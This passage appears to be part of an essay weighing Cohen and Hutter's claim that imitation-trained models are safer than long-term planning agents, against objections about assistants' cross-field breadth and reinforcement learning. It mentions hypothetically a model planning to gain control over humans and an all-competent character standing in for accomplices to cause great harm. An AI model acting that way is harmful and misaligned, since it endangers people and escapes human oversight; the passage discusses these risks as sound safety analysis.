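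This reply depends more directly on human limits than their other replies do. A model that imitated one novelist would be as helpless as the novelist, but a model that gave the villain the combined knowledge of programmers, chemists and lawyers might write a more workable plan than any novelist could. Cohen and Hutter could answer that human authors don't write such villains, so a faithful imitator wouldn't either. That answer works well for a base model that stays within each author's limits, but less well for an assistant, because developers train assistants to use their knowledge of every field.

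Such an assistant is already easy to tell apart from a human, because nobody can answer expert questions about tax law, organic chemistry and knitting within a minute. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee depends on being indistinguishable from a person, so it can't fully apply to the assistant. At most, the part about motives applies, if training has preserved them.

Cohen and Hutter also give some replies that don't depend on human limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a model able to predict how people plan must contain something that can plan, and that it might then plan to gain control over humans. Cohen and Hutter answer that planning is not the same as acting. Part of the network might work out which emails would get a computer built, but the computer won't be built unless something sends them. Greater breadth would improve the plan but wouldn't give that part of the network a way to carry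 it out.

Breadth could be dangerous even if the model has no aims of its own. Someone who wants to cause great harm may need help from people with other skills, and any of them could refuse or call the police. A character competent in all the necessary fields could replace them. Whether it would refuse depends on its training, not on how much it knows.

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term, including those trained by reinforcement learning. Developers train such agents to be as competent as possible rather than human-like, and Cohen and Hutter consider them a serious extinction risk. They want regulators to restrict these agents without placing the same burden on imitators.

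Current assistants often fall partly into both categories, because they learn first from human text and then from reinforcement learning. Imitation gives them knowledge of many fields, and reinforcement learning can reward them for using that knowledge to reach a goal. A regulator therefore couldn't treat such a system as a safe imitator just because most of its knowledge came from imitating people.
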